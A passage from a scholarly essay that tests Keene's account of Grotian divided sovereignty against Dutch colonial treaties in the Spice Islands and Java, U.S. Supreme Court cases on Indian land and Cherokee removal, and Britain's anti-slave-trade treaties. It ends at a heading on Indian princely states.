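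The same chapter also discusses unequal alliances, in which one party permanently accepts a lower place. Grotius maintains that the weaker party can remain sovereign, much as a Roman client remained a free man although he owed respect to a patron. In his view, burdens such as handing over ships or paying money leave sovereignty intact, but others reduce it, such as the treaty term that forbade Carthage to make war without Rome's permission.

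He then warns that a much stronger ally often gradually takes over the real sovereignty, especially if the alliance is perpetual and lets it put garrisons in the other's towns. If the weaker side puts up with this for long enough, Grotius thinks, the usurper acquires a right, and the former allies become subjects or at least share sovereignty with it. He therefore knew that protection could turn into rule, and he treated the result as lawful once resistance had stopped.

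### The treaty with Ternate

In 1606 a Spanish expedition from Manila captured Ternate, a small island whose sultan claimed authority over many of the places where cloves grew, and took the sultan away as a prisoner. The next year the Dutch admiral Cornelis Matelief made a treaty with the captured sultan's successor. The Ternatans accepted the States General, the federal assembly of the Dutch Republic, as their protector. The Dutch promised help against Spain and built a fort on the island, and in return the Ternatans agreed to sell all their cloves to the Dutch.

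| Power | The sultan and his council | The Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Peace with Spain | Needed Dutch agreement | Needed Ternatan agreement |
| Defence | Supplied men and boats | Supplied warships, a fort and its garrison |
| Sale of cloves | Gave up all other buyers | Became the only buyer |
| Courts, taxes and religion | Kept | No general authority over Ternatans |
| Judging whether someone had broken the treaty | No practical means of enforcement | Could enforce their own view by force |

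As van Ittersum explains in *Global Constitutionalism in the Early Modern Period* (2017), the Dutch East India Company's treaties in the Spice Islands promised the islanders protection if they sold everything they grew to the company for ever, at a price it fixed. The company also decided whether the islanders had kept their side of the bargain, and claimed the right to wage war on them as punishment if they had not. In this way it became a co-ruler of the islands, and later their only ruler.

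In Ternate the change took most of the century. In 1652 Sultan Mandarsyah, whom the Dutch had restored to his throne after a revolt, let them destroy the clove trees in his lands so that they could confine production to Ambon and a few nearby islands. He received a yearly payment, while the growers lost their livelihood. After a later sultan rebelled and lost, Ternate became the company's vassal in 1683. Grotius had said that perpetual alliances and foreign garrisons usually end this way. But the sultan's losses were different from his subjects', since for decades he gained money and protection against his rivals by giving away what other people produced.

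### The conquest of the Banda Islands

The Banda Islands, a group of seven about 2,000 kilometres east of Java, were famous for their nutmeg and mace. They had no king. Leading men called *orangkayas*, mostly rich from trade, met to settle disputes between villages and to negotiate with merchants. The islanders had stopped growing most of their own food and depended on ships that brought rice and cloth. If they signed an exclusive contract with one buyer, they could go hungry when that buyer sent too little rice.

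Until 1609 the Bandanese treated the Dutch as one customer among several. That year Pieter Verhoef arrived with a fleet and began building a fort on the island of Nera. Islanders killed him in May, but the Dutch finished the fort and obtained a treaty in August. Some Bandanese went on selling to Javanese and English traders. The Dutch East India Company considered this a breach of contract, even by villages whose leaders had never signed. Van Ittersum writes that Grotius fully supported the company's efforts to punish the Bandanese "rebels".

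She also shows that he reasoned about Banda as he did about the Dutch Revolt. In his view, the provincial assemblies of the Netherlands had shared sovereignty with Philip II. When Philip broke their agreement by taxing without consent, they could punish him as co-rulers, and by winning they acquired his powers. By the same reasoning, the company shared sovereignty with the Bandanese, and when they broke their agreement by selling to others, it could punish them and take their share of sovereignty. Either side could have used this argument, since a Bandanese lawyer could have accused the company of breaking the agreement by failing to deliver rice. But with no common court, the stronger side could act on its own interpretation. The company could therefore use an argument that had helped the weaker party escape an empire in Europe to gain an empire in the Banda Islands.

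England's rivalry with the Dutch gave the islanders some hope. In 1616 the people of Pulo Way formally acknowledged James I of England as their protector, just as the Dutch were preparing to attack. The Dutch took the island anyway. Refugees and local people on nearby Pulo Run then made a similar agreement with the English captain Nathaniel Courthope. In 1618 the people of Great Banda, where most of the nutmeg grew, beat off a Dutch assault.

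In June 1619 the Dutch and English companies signed a Treaty of Defence in London, which gave the English a third of the spice trade. Once the companies were allies, English merchants in the region no longer dared to obstruct the Dutch governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, or to help the Bandanese. Coen conquered Great Banda in 1621. The Dutch executed 48 orangkayas and shipped some 789 of their relatives (old people, women and children) into slavery in Batavia, the Dutch company's headquarters on Java. Only about 1,000 of an estimated 15,000 inhabitants remained, although some had escaped to neighbouring islands. The Dutch company divided the land into plots, leased them to Europeans, many of them its former soldiers, and imported slaves to work them.

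In Banda, an agreement between strong powers directly deprived a weaker people of outside help, so the case supports the weaker causal claim. But English help had not been enough to save Pulo Way, and Coen might have won even if the English had opposed him. The truce between the companies was brief, but it lasted long enough for the conquest. In 1623 the Dutch on Ambon executed ten Englishmen for an alleged plot.

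Some people at the time did not think a broken contract justified what Coen did. Van Ittersum (2016), in *Debating Natural Law in the Banda Islands*, cites Dutch accounts from 1622 that criticized the beheadings and the treatment of the prisoners. One of them warned of bad publicity for the company, a reasonable concern because Dutch propaganda had heavily emphasized Spanish cruelty in the Americas. During the German occupation of the Netherlands, two Dutch historians nevertheless defended the conquest as lawful by the standards of its own century.

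The same article helps explain why the companies took so much trouble over treaties with people they were ready to attack. Dutch and English officials presented their contracts to each other as proof of a prior claim, and negotiators in London and The Hague argued over the same documents. Both companies therefore had a reason to obtain islanders' signatures as evidence against European rivals, but little reason to care whether the signers had understood or freely agreed.

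### Residents and regents on Java

In most of the archipelago, unlike in Banda, the Dutch continued to govern through local rulers. On Java the main local officials were the regents, nobles who administered districts and had once served the island's kings. In 1808, after the company had collapsed and the Dutch state had taken over, Governor-General Herman Willem Daendels turned the regents in Dutch territory into salaried officials. Each Dutch resident supervised several regents. Officials liked to describe the resident as the regent's elder brother, whom the regent was expected to obey.

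The British occupied Java from 1811 to 1816 and made treaties with its two main remaining courts, Surakarta and Yogyakarta. *Sovereignty and Treaties as Colonial Instruments* describes the treaties as "legal pantomimes" for an audience in London, made up of the company's directors, Parliament and the Crown. British officials wrote as if they were dealing with sovereigns who had broken their word, which let them present their own attacks as self-defence. On this evidence, talk of a Javanese ruler's sovereignty does not prove that the British let him exercise much of it.

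When the Dutch returned, they fought a five-year war against a Javanese revolt, and in 1830 they introduced the Cultivation System. Villages had to grow coffee, sugar or indigo for the government, nominally on a fifth of their land but often on more. Regents regained hereditary office and received a percentage of the crops delivered, which gave them a reason to press the villages hard. In the 1850s the profits supplied about a third of the Dutch state's revenue.

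The regents' authority was supposed to protect ordinary Javanese from foreign interference. In 1856 Eduard Douwes Dekker, a Dutch official in the district of Lebak, accused the local regent of extorting labour and buffaloes from villagers. The governor-general rebuked Dekker and transferred him. Dekker resigned and later told the story in his novel *Max Havelaar*. The colonial government needed the regent it supervised and had a share in what he collected, unlike the imperial courts that heard German peasants' complaints.

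The regents are also weaker evidence for divided sovereignty than they first appear. After 1808 the government could appoint, pay and dismiss them, so they exercised its powers and had few of their own. Divided sovereignty in the strict sense survived at the Javanese courts and in the outer islands, where well over two hundred rulers still had agreements with the Dutch in the early twentieth century. Even there it was shrinking, because from 1898 the government replaced many of the detailed contracts with a "short declaration", in which a ruler recognized Dutch sovereignty, gave up foreign relations and promised to obey any instructions he received.

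Queen Wilhelmina announced the Netherlands' moral duty to the people of the Indies in 1901, almost three centuries after the treaty with Ternate. Until then the Dutch had mostly wanted spices, coffee and revenue. This agrees with Keene's view that civilization became the declared purpose of colonial rule only gradually. The aim of civilizing the Indies therefore cannot explain why the Dutch began to divide sovereignty there, because they adopted that aim long afterward.

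### The argument from uncultivated land

Keene's other Grotian proposition concerns land. Grotius thinks that people originally held everything in common and came to own things by occupying them. He cites some peoples of America as still living in something like the original condition. In *De Jure Belli ac Pacis*, he says that if a people has empty and unproductive land within its territory, it ought to give that land to foreigners who ask for it, and the foreigners may even take it. The settlers must live under the original people's government, however, because the land still has a ruler even though it has no owner. He also ridicules the idea that discovery gives anyone a right to land that others already hold, even if the holders are wicked, mistaken about God or slow-witted.

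Grotius's rule would have made English farmers in Virginia subjects of the local chiefs, but later writers dropped this condition. John Locke, the English philosopher, argued in 1689 that people make land their own by working it, and he used America as his example of land not yet worked. In *The Law of Nations* (1758), the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel argued that every nation has a duty to farm its land, because otherwise the earth could not feed its growing population. In his view, peoples who live by hunting and herding take up more land than they need, and cannot complain if more industrious nations settle on part of it.

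Vattel called the conquest of Peru and Mexico a plain usurpation because those empires were civilized. He distinguished it from the colonization of North America, whose inhabitants, he wrote, "rather ranged through than inhabited" the land. Even there, he said colonists should keep within just limits, and he praised the New England Puritans and William Penn for buying land from the Indians.

This was a poor description of North America. Many peoples of the eastern woodlands grew maize, beans and squash, and the first English settlers had survived partly on their harvests. Women did most of the farming, and fields moved as the soil wore out, so Europeans who expected to see men ploughing fenced fields often failed to recognize it as farming. Europeans also did not apply the argument to the game parks of English dukes, but used it to decide how much land another people needed.

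### From nations with treaties to removal

In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the United States Supreme Court had to decide what rights the Indians had to their land. Thomas Johnson and other speculators had bought land directly from the Illinois and Piankeshaw Indians in the 1770s, while William M'Intosh had bought land from the federal government. Johnson's heirs claimed that their title was better because it was older. M'Intosh's lawyers cited Grotius, Pufendorf and Locke to argue that hunters could not own the vast tracts they wandered over.

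Chief Justice John Marshall ruled for M'Intosh, but he declined to decide whether farmers had an abstract right to displace hunters. He relied on a rule that European governments had made for one another. They all wanted American land, he wrote, and to avoid war among themselves they had agreed that the nation that discovered a region would have the sole right to acquire it from the inhabitants. The Indians kept a right to live on the land and use it but could sell only to that nation's government, whose rights the United States had inherited. Marshall admitted that the claim was extravagant, but he wrote that "conquest gives a title which the courts of the conqueror cannot deny".

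He oversimplified the history, since the empires fought repeatedly over North America and often disputed each other's claims. But under the legal rule, European governments showed restraint toward one another at the direct expense of Indian nations. They avoided bidding against one another, so each Indian nation faced a single buyer. The Dutch clove monopoly had also left sellers with a single buyer, but there the company had to exclude its rivals itself.

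The decision does not fit Keene's use of Grotius very well. Grotius allowed private persons like Johnson to acquire property across borders, but Johnson lost because only a government could acquire Indian land. In practice, private appropriation came back. Settlers often determined where and when the government bought land by moving onto it first, after which officials negotiated a cession. From 1841 a general law let many squatters buy their farms at the minimum price.

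Marshall faced the question of government in *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831). Georgia had extended its own laws over Cherokee territory and declared Cherokee laws void, and the Cherokees asked the Court to stop it. They could sue there only if they were a foreign state. Marshall accepted that they were a distinct political society, capable of governing itself. But they had placed themselves under American protection by treaty, and he classed such peoples as "domestic dependent nations", whose relation to the United States resembled that of a ward to a guardian. The Court therefore had no power to hear the case. Pearcey (2016), in *The Exclusions of Civilization*, describes how states excluded Indigenous peoples from international society by forcibly including them within their own borders. Marshall's ruling did this to the Cherokees by classing them as "domestic", which denied them the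 standing of a foreign state.

A year later, in *Worcester v. Georgia*, the Court heard an appeal from a missionary whom Georgia had imprisoned and ruled that the state's laws had no force in Cherokee country. Marshall now cited Vattel for the rule that a weak nation does not give up self-government by accepting a stronger one's protection. This is Grotius's doctrine of unequal alliances, almost unchanged. Under the ruling, the Cherokees kept their internal government but gave up foreign relations and the free sale of land.

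Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, and President Andrew Jackson told it that moving the tribes west would give them time to become civilized. But the Cherokees already had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper in their own script, and the richest of them owned cotton plantations and slaves. They had gone a long way towards what American officials meant by civilization, and the argument that settlers could take uncultivated land did not apply to them. Georgians wanted the land because it was good for cotton and had gold in it. The state began giving it away by lottery in 1832, while its Cherokee owners still lived there.

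In 1835 a small group of Cherokees, without authority from the nation's elected government, signed a treaty that exchanged all the nation's eastern land for territory in the west and five million dollars. Principal Chief John Ross sent Congress a protest with more than 15,000 names. The Senate ratified the treaty in 1836 with one vote more than the required two-thirds. Two years later soldiers rounded up most of the roughly 16,000 Cherokees for the journey west. The number who died is commonly estimated at about 4,000.

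Colonizers went from dividing authority with local rulers to taking land where they wanted the land itself. Someone buying cloves or collecting coffee needs growers and someone to keep order among them, so it makes sense to keep a sultan or regent in place. A settler who wants a farm needs the present occupants to leave, so he needs their government only to sign the cession, and a faction can sign if the government refuses. On Banda, an intermediate case, the company would have settled for the growers' obedience, but when they kept choosing their own customers, it replaced them and took the land.

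Even in the west, self-government did not protect Indian land. In 1887 Congress began to divide reservations into family farms, believing that private property would civilize the Indians, and opened much of the remaining land to settlers. Indian holdings fell from about 138 million acres to about 48 million by 1934. Keene's claim that colonial governments enforced individuals' property rights is accurate here, but many Indians received these rights without asking for them and soon lost the land.

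Rivalry among the powers had long protected Indian nations, which could trade and ally with the French against the British, and later with the British or Spanish against the Americans. Agreements among the powers ended this protection. In the peace negotiations at Ghent in 1814, Britain demanded a permanent Indian territory between the United States and Canada, then dropped the demand to obtain peace. In 1819 Spain agreed to give up Florida. By 1830 the Cherokees could appeal only to American courts and American opinion. Their case, like Banda's, is evidence that restraint among strong powers could make conquest easier. Rivals could also leave for other reasons. Tidore, Ternate's neighbour, relied on Spanish support until Spain withdrew its garrisons in 1663 to defend Manila, and four years later its sultan accepted a Dutch monopoly. In each case the weaker side lost a second power to turn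 to.

### Whether colonial officials followed Grotius

Keene claims little about whether nineteenth-century officials invoked Grotius, though Armitage complains that he never shows them doing so. In *Colonialism, imperialism and extra-European international politics* (2009), the online version of his book's third chapter, Keene calls both colonial practices "radical extensions" of Grotius's position and doubts that Grotius would have endorsed either without reservation.

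Keene is more cautious about the Dutch company in Grotius's lifetime than the evidence requires. Grotius drafted the company's letters, negotiated for it and supported its punishment of the Bandanese. Keene is not cautious enough about land, because American practice broke Grotius's condition that the original people continue to rule.

American lawyers used Grotius's ideas, usually at second hand. M'Intosh's counsel cited him on property, and Marshall took the doctrine of unequal alliances from Vattel. Jeffery's *Hugo Grotius and the invention of the 'Grotian tradition' in international relations* (2004) traces Grotius's influence through Pufendorf to the American jurists James Kent and Henry Wheaton, which is another possible link. Wheaton was the Supreme Court's reporter when it decided *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, and in his later textbook he classed the Indian nations as semi-sovereign states.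 But Jeffery argues that these writers inherited a moral tradition from Grotius, so their place in it does not prove they learned about divided sovereignty from him. Vattel's role makes it hard to explain colonial rule by a single theory, because American lawyers could find in the same book a reason to settle on Indian land and a reason to leave Indian governments alone.

Armitage's objection holds for nineteenth-century Java. The Dutch had few officials there and found a working hierarchy of Javanese nobles when they arrived. They could see without any theory that governing through this hierarchy was cheap. The common-justification reading therefore has some support among lawyers in the United States but very little among officials on Java.

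Armitage also objects that divided sovereignty hardly describes European activity in Latin America, Australia or much of Africa. He is plainly right about Australia. The British Crown made no treaties with Aboriginal peoples, and when the settler John Batman claimed to have bought land from some of them in 1835, the governor declared the purchase void. Keene could answer that his pattern has two parts, divided sovereignty and appropriation, and that Australia belongs under the second. This is reasonable, but it makes the thesis harder to refute, since most colonies involved either shared government or taking land. Grotius's version of appropriation also would not cover Australia, because Britain claimed the right to govern as well as the land.

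In Latin America the Spanish Crown claimed full sovereignty, but often left Indian nobles in charge of towns that paid tribute and supplied labour. It also made treaties on frontiers it could not conquer. Van Ittersum cites the historian Tamar Herzog, who regards such treaties in South America as instruments of containment. Armitage concedes that the opposite theory, in which sovereignty is always whole, describes these regions no better. His objection therefore limits how far Keene can generalize, but does not favour the conventional account.

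### When Europeans were the weaker party

The legal historian C. H. Alexandrowicz raised a different objection in *An Introduction to the History of the Law of Nations in the East Indies* (1967). He argued that from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century European and Asian rulers made treaties as equals, under a law of nations that both regarded as universal, and that European lawyers restricted that law to a family of civilized nations only in the nineteenth century. Grotius gives this view some support in *The Free Sea*, where he insisted that the peoples of Java, Ceylon and the Moluccas had their own kings and laws, so the Portuguese could not claim to have discovered those islands.

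In *International Order in Diversity* (2015), Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman describe an Indian Ocean in which polities as different as empires, trading companies and port cities dealt with one another for some three centuries without becoming alike. Europeans mostly wanted to control sea routes, and the great Asian rulers mostly cared about land, so the two could coexist. Europeans who wanted to trade on land often had to accept a subordinate position.

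In Japan, the Dutch East India Company called itself the shogun's faithful servant because Japan could have expelled it with little loss. In 1628 the company's governor on Taiwan, Pieter Nuyts, quarrelled with Japanese merchants, so the shogun's government stopped Dutch trade. In 1632 the company handed Nuyts over to the Japanese, who held him for four years. Eleven years earlier, the same company had destroyed Bandanese society over its nutmeg contracts.

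Equal treaties in the seventeenth century do not contradict Keene, because he dates the full separation of the two orders to the nineteenth century. Van Ittersum's evidence also weakens Alexandrowicz's argument, because a treaty formally made between sovereigns could include a permanent monopoly, a foreign garrison and a right to punish. She agrees that Europeans struggled to gain a foothold in many parts of the world, but warns against forgetting how unequal the two sides were in places like Banda.

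The objection still counts against Keene's claim that colonial systems took shape alongside the Westphalian one. In seventeenth-century Asia, colonial systems existed on small islands and around fortified ports. Elsewhere, Europeans generally respected a ruler's independence if he was strong enough to insist on it, much as they did in Europe. A ruler's strength mattered more than his location, and it could change. In the mid-seventeenth century the Dutch company sent embassies with gifts to Mataram, the most powerful kingdom on Java, whose court regarded the gifts as tribute. Over the following decades the company supported one claimant after another in Mataram's wars of succession and took trade privileges and territory in return. In 1749 the dying king, Pakubuwana II, signed a treaty ceding sovereignty over the whole kingdom to the company.

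## British treaties against the slave trade

Europeans in Asia generally respected rulers who were strong enough to demand respect, so strength might explain much of what Keene attributes to ideas about civilization. Keene's later *A Case Study of the Construction of International Hierarchy* (2007) takes up this question by comparing the treaties that Britain made in the early nineteenth century to suppress the slave trade. Britain pursued one aim with many kinds of partner over a few decades, so the comparison is about as controlled as diplomatic history allows.

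Keene sorts Britain's treaty partners into four groups: the seafaring states of Europe, the young American republics, the Muslim rulers of North and East Africa, and the West African coastal rulers whom the British called "Native Chiefs". He accepts that a partner's strength influenced the terms it got, but concludes that a legal doctrine from the late eighteenth century mattered more. The doctrine made treaties an important source of international law and separated a "family of civilized nations" from "barbarous peoples".

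### Why Britain needed consent

Parliament banned British subjects from the slave trade in 1807. While the Napoleonic Wars lasted, the navy could also stop foreign slave ships, because a state at war may search neutral ships for goods bound for its enemy. From 1810 British courts condemned captured neutral slave ships unless the owner could prove that his country still allowed the trade.

Britain lost this legal basis when peace came. In 1817 Sir William Scott, judge of the High Court of Admiralty, ruled on *Le Louis*, a French slave ship that the navy had seized the year before. Scott held that all states were equal and independent, so in peacetime none could search another's ships on the high seas without that state's consent. Any navy could seize pirates, but he refused to class slave traders as pirates.

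Britain first sought consent from all the powers jointly. At Vienna in 1815, eight of them condemned the slave trade but agreed on no means of enforcement, and in 1818 the great powers rejected a mutual right of search. Britain then obtained consent from one government at a time. Brito (2023), in *Seeking Capture, Resisting Seizure*, a legal history of the treaty with Brazil, counts 45 treaties that followed a first full agreement with Portugal in 1817. They date from 1817 to 1845 and involve at least 31 parties. Only seven were with African chiefs, because Britain was just beginning to make treaties on that coast. Thirteen were with new American states, although her list of these includes one that Haiti made with France and two that only supplemented earlier agreements.

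### What the different partners agreed to

The 1817 agreement with Portugal contained what Brito calls the triple formula. Each side's warships could visit the other's merchant ships, detain those they suspected of slave trading, and take them before a court called a mixed commission. Each government appointed a judge and an arbitrator to the court, and if the judges disagreed, they drew lots to decide which arbitrator would settle the case. Martinez (2008), in *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law*, finds that these courts heard more than 600 cases and freed almost 80,000 people.

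At first a warship could usually seize a slave ship only if captives were on board, and some crews threw them into the sea to avoid losing the ship. In 1823 the Dutch accepted an "equipment clause", which later treaties copied. Under it, shackles, spare planks for a slave deck or far more water casks than the crew needed were enough to condemn a ship, unless its owner could explain them.

Spain, the Netherlands and Brazil accepted the triple formula. So did Chile, Argentina, Uruguay, Bolivia and Ecuador, though these five refused to have the courts on their territory and sent no members to the ones in Sierra Leone. France agreed in 1831 and 1833 to mutual search within certain zones, but French courts would try French ships. The United States, which had gone to war in 1812 partly over British searches, promised in 1842 only to patrol alongside the British and refused any right of search until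 1862.

Britain also negotiated differently with different countries. McGregor (2019), in *Lord Palmerston and British Anti-Slavery, 1830-1865*, describes how Palmerston, the foreign secretary for most of the 1830s, ranked countries on what he called a "scale of civilisation". He invited the smaller European states to join the Anglo-French conventions, and gave his diplomats a form letter with blanks for the names of the country, its foreign minister and its head of state. In 1835 British envoys in South America received a standard draft, copied almost entirely from the treaty with Spain. Prussia and Russia declined to join conventions that others had negotiated, so Palmerston had to start new talks with them.

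The smaller states gained from joining the French agreement. France had been strong enough to insist on trying its own ships, and Tuscany, the Hanse towns and Haiti kept the same right by accepting the French model. Spain and Portugal had to let British judges share in trying their ships.

Britain asked for much more in Africa. It made a treaty with Lagos, a port in what is now Nigeria, on 1 January 1852, just after its navy had bombarded the town and replaced King Kosoko with his rival Akitoye.

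| | France, 1831 and 1833 | Brazil, 1826 | Lagos, 1852 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Equal rights and duties | Equal on paper, though Britain did nearly all the searching | The king and chiefs made almost all the promises |
| Ships | Mutual search within agreed zones | Mutual search | British officers could seize Lagos boats anywhere if they carried on the slave trade |
| Trial of captured ships | Courts of the ship's own country | Mixed courts in Rio de Janeiro and Sierra Leone | No court named |
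| Force on land | No permission | No permission | Britain could suppress the trade by force and destroy slave traders' buildings |

The treaties differ even in their opening articles. In the 1841 treaty with Ecuador, reproduced in the British statute collection *Legislation on the slave trade*, both countries declare the slave trade abolished for ever. The Lagos treaty abolishes the export of slaves only from the territories of the king and chiefs.

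The Muslim rulers' position is harder to classify. The Imam of Muscat governed Zanzibar and much of the East African coast, and under an agreement of 1845 he could still move slaves between his own African ports. According to the *Papers Respecting the Slave Trade on the East Coast of Africa*, he agreed in 1850 that British ships could enter harbours from which slaves were leaving against his orders, seize the vessels and destroy the sheds (barracoons) where traders held their captives. He gave up some control of his coast, as the king of Lagos later did, but in his case the British were at least nominally enforcing the ruler's own orders.

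### Doctrine and strength

The terms got worse as recognized states got weaker, but they dropped sharply between the weakest of these states and the African rulers. Keene's doctrine explains that drop better than strength does. If strength alone had decided the terms, they should have worsened steadily from France down to the weakest partner, and a weak American republic should have fared about as badly as Lagos. Bolivia had a short stretch of desert coast and practically no navy. It was in no position to search British merchant ships, yet Britain gave it the right to do so and did not seek the right to land troops there.

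Haiti, founded by people who had freed themselves from slavery, obtained reciprocal terms in 1839, which makes the doctrine look less like a simple matter of race. The philosopher Dugald Stewart had taught Palmerston at university in Edinburgh that differences between Africans and Europeans came mainly from education. McGregor thinks Palmerston believed a country could gain or lose civilization. In practice, Palmerston still ranked all the African nations at the bottom.

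Practical usefulness may explain some of the difference between the treaties. Traders loaded slaves on the African coast, so permission to burn their barracoons was worth having there, and a West African chief with a fleet of canoes would have had little use for a right to search British merchant ships. But usefulness doesn't explain why Britain wrote an equally useless right into its treaty with Bolivia, or why it didn't ask Brazil for the power to destroy depots on the Brazilian coast, where smugglers landed captives by the thousand.

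Brito argues that the idea of civilization came to dominate policy against the slave trade only in the second half of the nineteenth century, although the Vienna declaration of 1815 had referred to civilized countries. She suggests a more practical reason for making treaties. Lawyers disagreed about whether natural law, custom or national statutes determined if the trade was legal, and a written agreement avoided that dispute.

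This explains why Britain wanted treaties, but not why it wrote such different ones for different partners. *Le Louis* also provides some earlier evidence for Keene's distinction. Scott affirmed the equality of states in that judgment, but he also wrote that the institutions of "barbarous communities" in Africa invited the slave trade. He did not ask whether an African ruler also had rights that the British navy must respect.

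In 1840 King Siaka claimed such rights when the navy was blockading the Gallinas coast, south of Sierra Leone, to stop the slave trade. He and his allies protested in a letter that the law of nations applied to them too, although they were Africans, and that it forbade blockading a foreign port in peacetime. Spanish slave traders may have drafted the letter for them, but the argument was close to Scott's, since a blockade, like the search of neutral ships, is a right of war. That autumn Captain Joseph Denman landed, burned a trader's barracoons, took 841 captives to freedom in Sierra Leone and obtained a treaty that nobody had authorized him to make. The chiefs later said they had signed it at gunpoint.

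The case that doctrine mattered more than strength has two weaknesses. Every partner that Britain regarded as barbarous was also far weaker than Britain, so nobody can know how it would have treated a "barbarous" ruler with a navy like France's. Strength also affected who counted as civilized, so the doctrine was not entirely separate from power. In a private memorandum, Palmerston complained that Russia lacked civil and religious liberty and cared for progress only when it helped the army. McGregor concludes that he nevertheless ranked Russia among the most advanced powers because of its military strength.

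### The coercion of Portugal and Brazil

Britain coerced Portugal and Brazil, although both were recognized members of the family of civilized nations. Under the agreement of 1817, Portuguese ships could still trade in slaves south of the equator. British captains were supposed to respect that limit, and the courts could hear cases only against ships of certain nationalities. In 1833 the navy captured the *Maria da Gloria* with 432 Africans on board. The Anglo-Brazilian court in Rio decided that the ship was Portuguese, so it had no jurisdiction. The captors sailed the ship back across the Atlantic to Sierra Leone, where the court returned it to its owner. In all, 208 of the captives died. The ship then made a third crossing, to Bahia in Brazil, with survivors still on board.

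The courts had done what the treaties required, and respect between sovereign states had protected a slave trader at the expense of his captives. Britain tried to get a stronger treaty from Portugal. When the talks failed, Parliament passed an Act in 1839 that let the navy seize Portuguese slave ships on either side of the equator, without Portugal's consent, and bring them before British courts. In 1842 Portugal signed a new treaty that included the right of search, mixed courts and the equipment clause.

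Brazil, which had become independent from Portugal in 1822, agreed in its 1826 treaty with Britain that the slave trade would become illegal for Brazilians three years after ratification, and that anyone who continued it would be guilty of piracy. The provisions on search and mixed courts ran out in March 1845, and Brazil declined to renew them. Lord Aberdeen, then foreign secretary, responded that August with an Act of Parliament under which British courts alone would try Brazilian slavers. He relied on the article about piracy, which had no expiry date.

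In 1850 Britain's law officers, the government's legal advisers, told the Admiralty that nothing in existing legislation limited where the navy could capture slave ships under the Brazilian flag. From June British warships captured them inside Brazilian harbours, although under customary law the sea within three nautical miles of a coast was sovereign territory. People at Paranaguá resisted, and a local judge there called the British action real piracy. In September the Brazilian parliament passed a much stricter law against the trade, and this time the government enforced it.

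Power explains these episodes better than doctrine does. France was also a civilized state, and its parliament and press were furious about British searches. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape 1999), a study of why states accept heavy losses for moral aims, describes how Britain had to suspend its right to search French ships in 1845. A convention signed that May let British officers stop a ship flying the French flag only to check that it was entitled to fly it. Three months later the British Parliament passed an Act giving British courts power over Brazilian ships. It passed no such Act against the United States, although slave traders also used the American flag heavily.

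The doctrine still affected how Britain justified itself and what it did after it had won. The British government thought it needed a Brazilian promise to justify acting against Brazil, and it found one in an old treaty. Portugal's new treaty restored courts in which Portuguese judges sat. A Brazilian law, enforced by Brazilian officials, finally closed Brazil to slave ships. The king of Lagos, by contrast, had to accept a clause that let British officers suppress the trade themselves on his territory. Strength could also explain part of this difference, since Brazil was enormous and would have been very hard to occupy.

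Doctrine and strength therefore seem to explain different things. A government's place inside or outside the family of civilized nations largely decided whether its treaty was reciprocal and whether the British could use force on its land. Among the governments inside, strength decided whether Britain would accept a refusal. Keene's ranking of doctrine above strength holds for the treaty texts, but much less well for what the navy did when a weaker government would not sign.

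### A humane aim in unequal treaties

Britain's aim of suppressing the slave trade was more than a pretext. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the effort, mostly from disease, and that it cost Britain an average of 1.8 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. Most of this was lost business, such as supplying slave traders and exporting to its sugar colonies. The navy, diplomats and courts together cost only about 0.05 percent of national income. Britain gained little in return, and its West African bases were far from the main trade routes. Kaufmann and Pape credit British efforts with ending about four-fifths of the Atlantic slave trade, and Martinez argues that this took both law and force.

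The government also expected Africans to benefit from trade with Britain. *William Allen's Narrative of the 1841 Niger expedition* reproduces the instructions that Allen and three other commissioners received before they went up the river. The commissioners were to help end the slave trade and replace it with a "friendly commercial intercourse". The *Treaty between the Queen of Great Britain, and Obi Osaï*, which they made with a ruler on the lower Niger, let British vessels use the river and its tributaries free of tolls. Only the queen could approve or change its terms. If Obi broke them, he would face her "severe displeasure" and lose the trade duties that the treaty promised him.

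The Lagos treaty likewise combined a ban on exporting slaves with a promise that British subjects could trade freely and that no other country's traders would get better terms. The king and chiefs also agreed to end human sacrifice and the killing of prisoners of war, and to protect missionaries who were spreading Christianity and "extending the benefits of civilization". Lagos was giving up part of its control over trade, criminal law, religion and the use of force, which are the separable powers of government that Keene had traced back to Grotius. Britain would judge whether Lagos had complied. None of the treaties with European or American states required anything similar.

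Kosoko and the merchants around him had used the powers they lost to sell people, and the captives waiting in the barracoons had good reason to welcome a foreign navy. The treaty required the chiefs to hand over slaves they were holding for export, so that the British could free them in a colony. But it banned only sales abroad, so it did nothing for slaves who stayed in Lagos. The agreement with Muscat similarly left slavery in place on the East African coast.

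Many of the people the courts freed did not get full freedom, because they first had to serve as apprentices under the government of the place where the court sat. In 1850 a group working in the Casa de Correção, a prison in Rio, wrote to the British consul that they had served nineteen years instead of the fourteen they owed, and asked if they were to be slaves until they died. He filed the letter with a survey he was making of freed Africans in the city. Britain was willing to fight in Brazilian harbours that year to stop more captives arriving, but no treaty gave it the power to enforce the rights of those already there.

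Texas was also weak and under pressure when it signed the treaty between *Her Majesty and the republick of Texas*. Texans disliked the agreement, but Britain made it a condition of recognizing their independence. In return, Texas gained recognition as a state and an equal right to board British ships. Akitoye, by contrast, received a throne that depended on British protection. His successor, King Dosunmu, was even less secure, and in 1861 he ceded Lagos to Britain under the threat of another bombardment, though he kept his title.

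Britain and France had meanwhile agreed not to compete over such treaties. Their convention of 1845 settled their quarrel over equal rights at sea by ending British searches of French ships, and it also arranged for the two powers to share their agreements with African rulers. As the convention required, the last article of the Lagos treaty allowed France to become a party at any time. This fits the weaker causal claim, that restraint among strong states could leave a weaker one without an ally, although only a French refusal to help Lagos would confirm it.

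## The Indian princely states under British paramountcy

King Dosunmu of Lagos kept little more than his title after he ceded his town to Britain, but hundreds of Indian rulers kept courts, taxes and armies under British supervision until 1947. Saksena (2020), in *Jousting Over Jurisdiction*, judges that they had more substantial sovereignty than any other local rulers in the British Empire. India therefore best shows how divided sovereignty worked from day to day.

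Saksena counts about 600 princely states, with two-fifths of the land and a third of the people of British-ruled South Asia. Pillai (2025), in *From international to imperial*, gives 562 states in 1930, also with a third of the people but only a quarter of the land. The 1931 census supports Saksena's figure for land, but it counted about 81 million of India's 353 million people in the states, less than a quarter. Hyderabad was nearly as large as Great Britain, while some states in Kathiawar, a peninsula in western India, consisted of a few villages.

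### Troops in exchange for foreign policy

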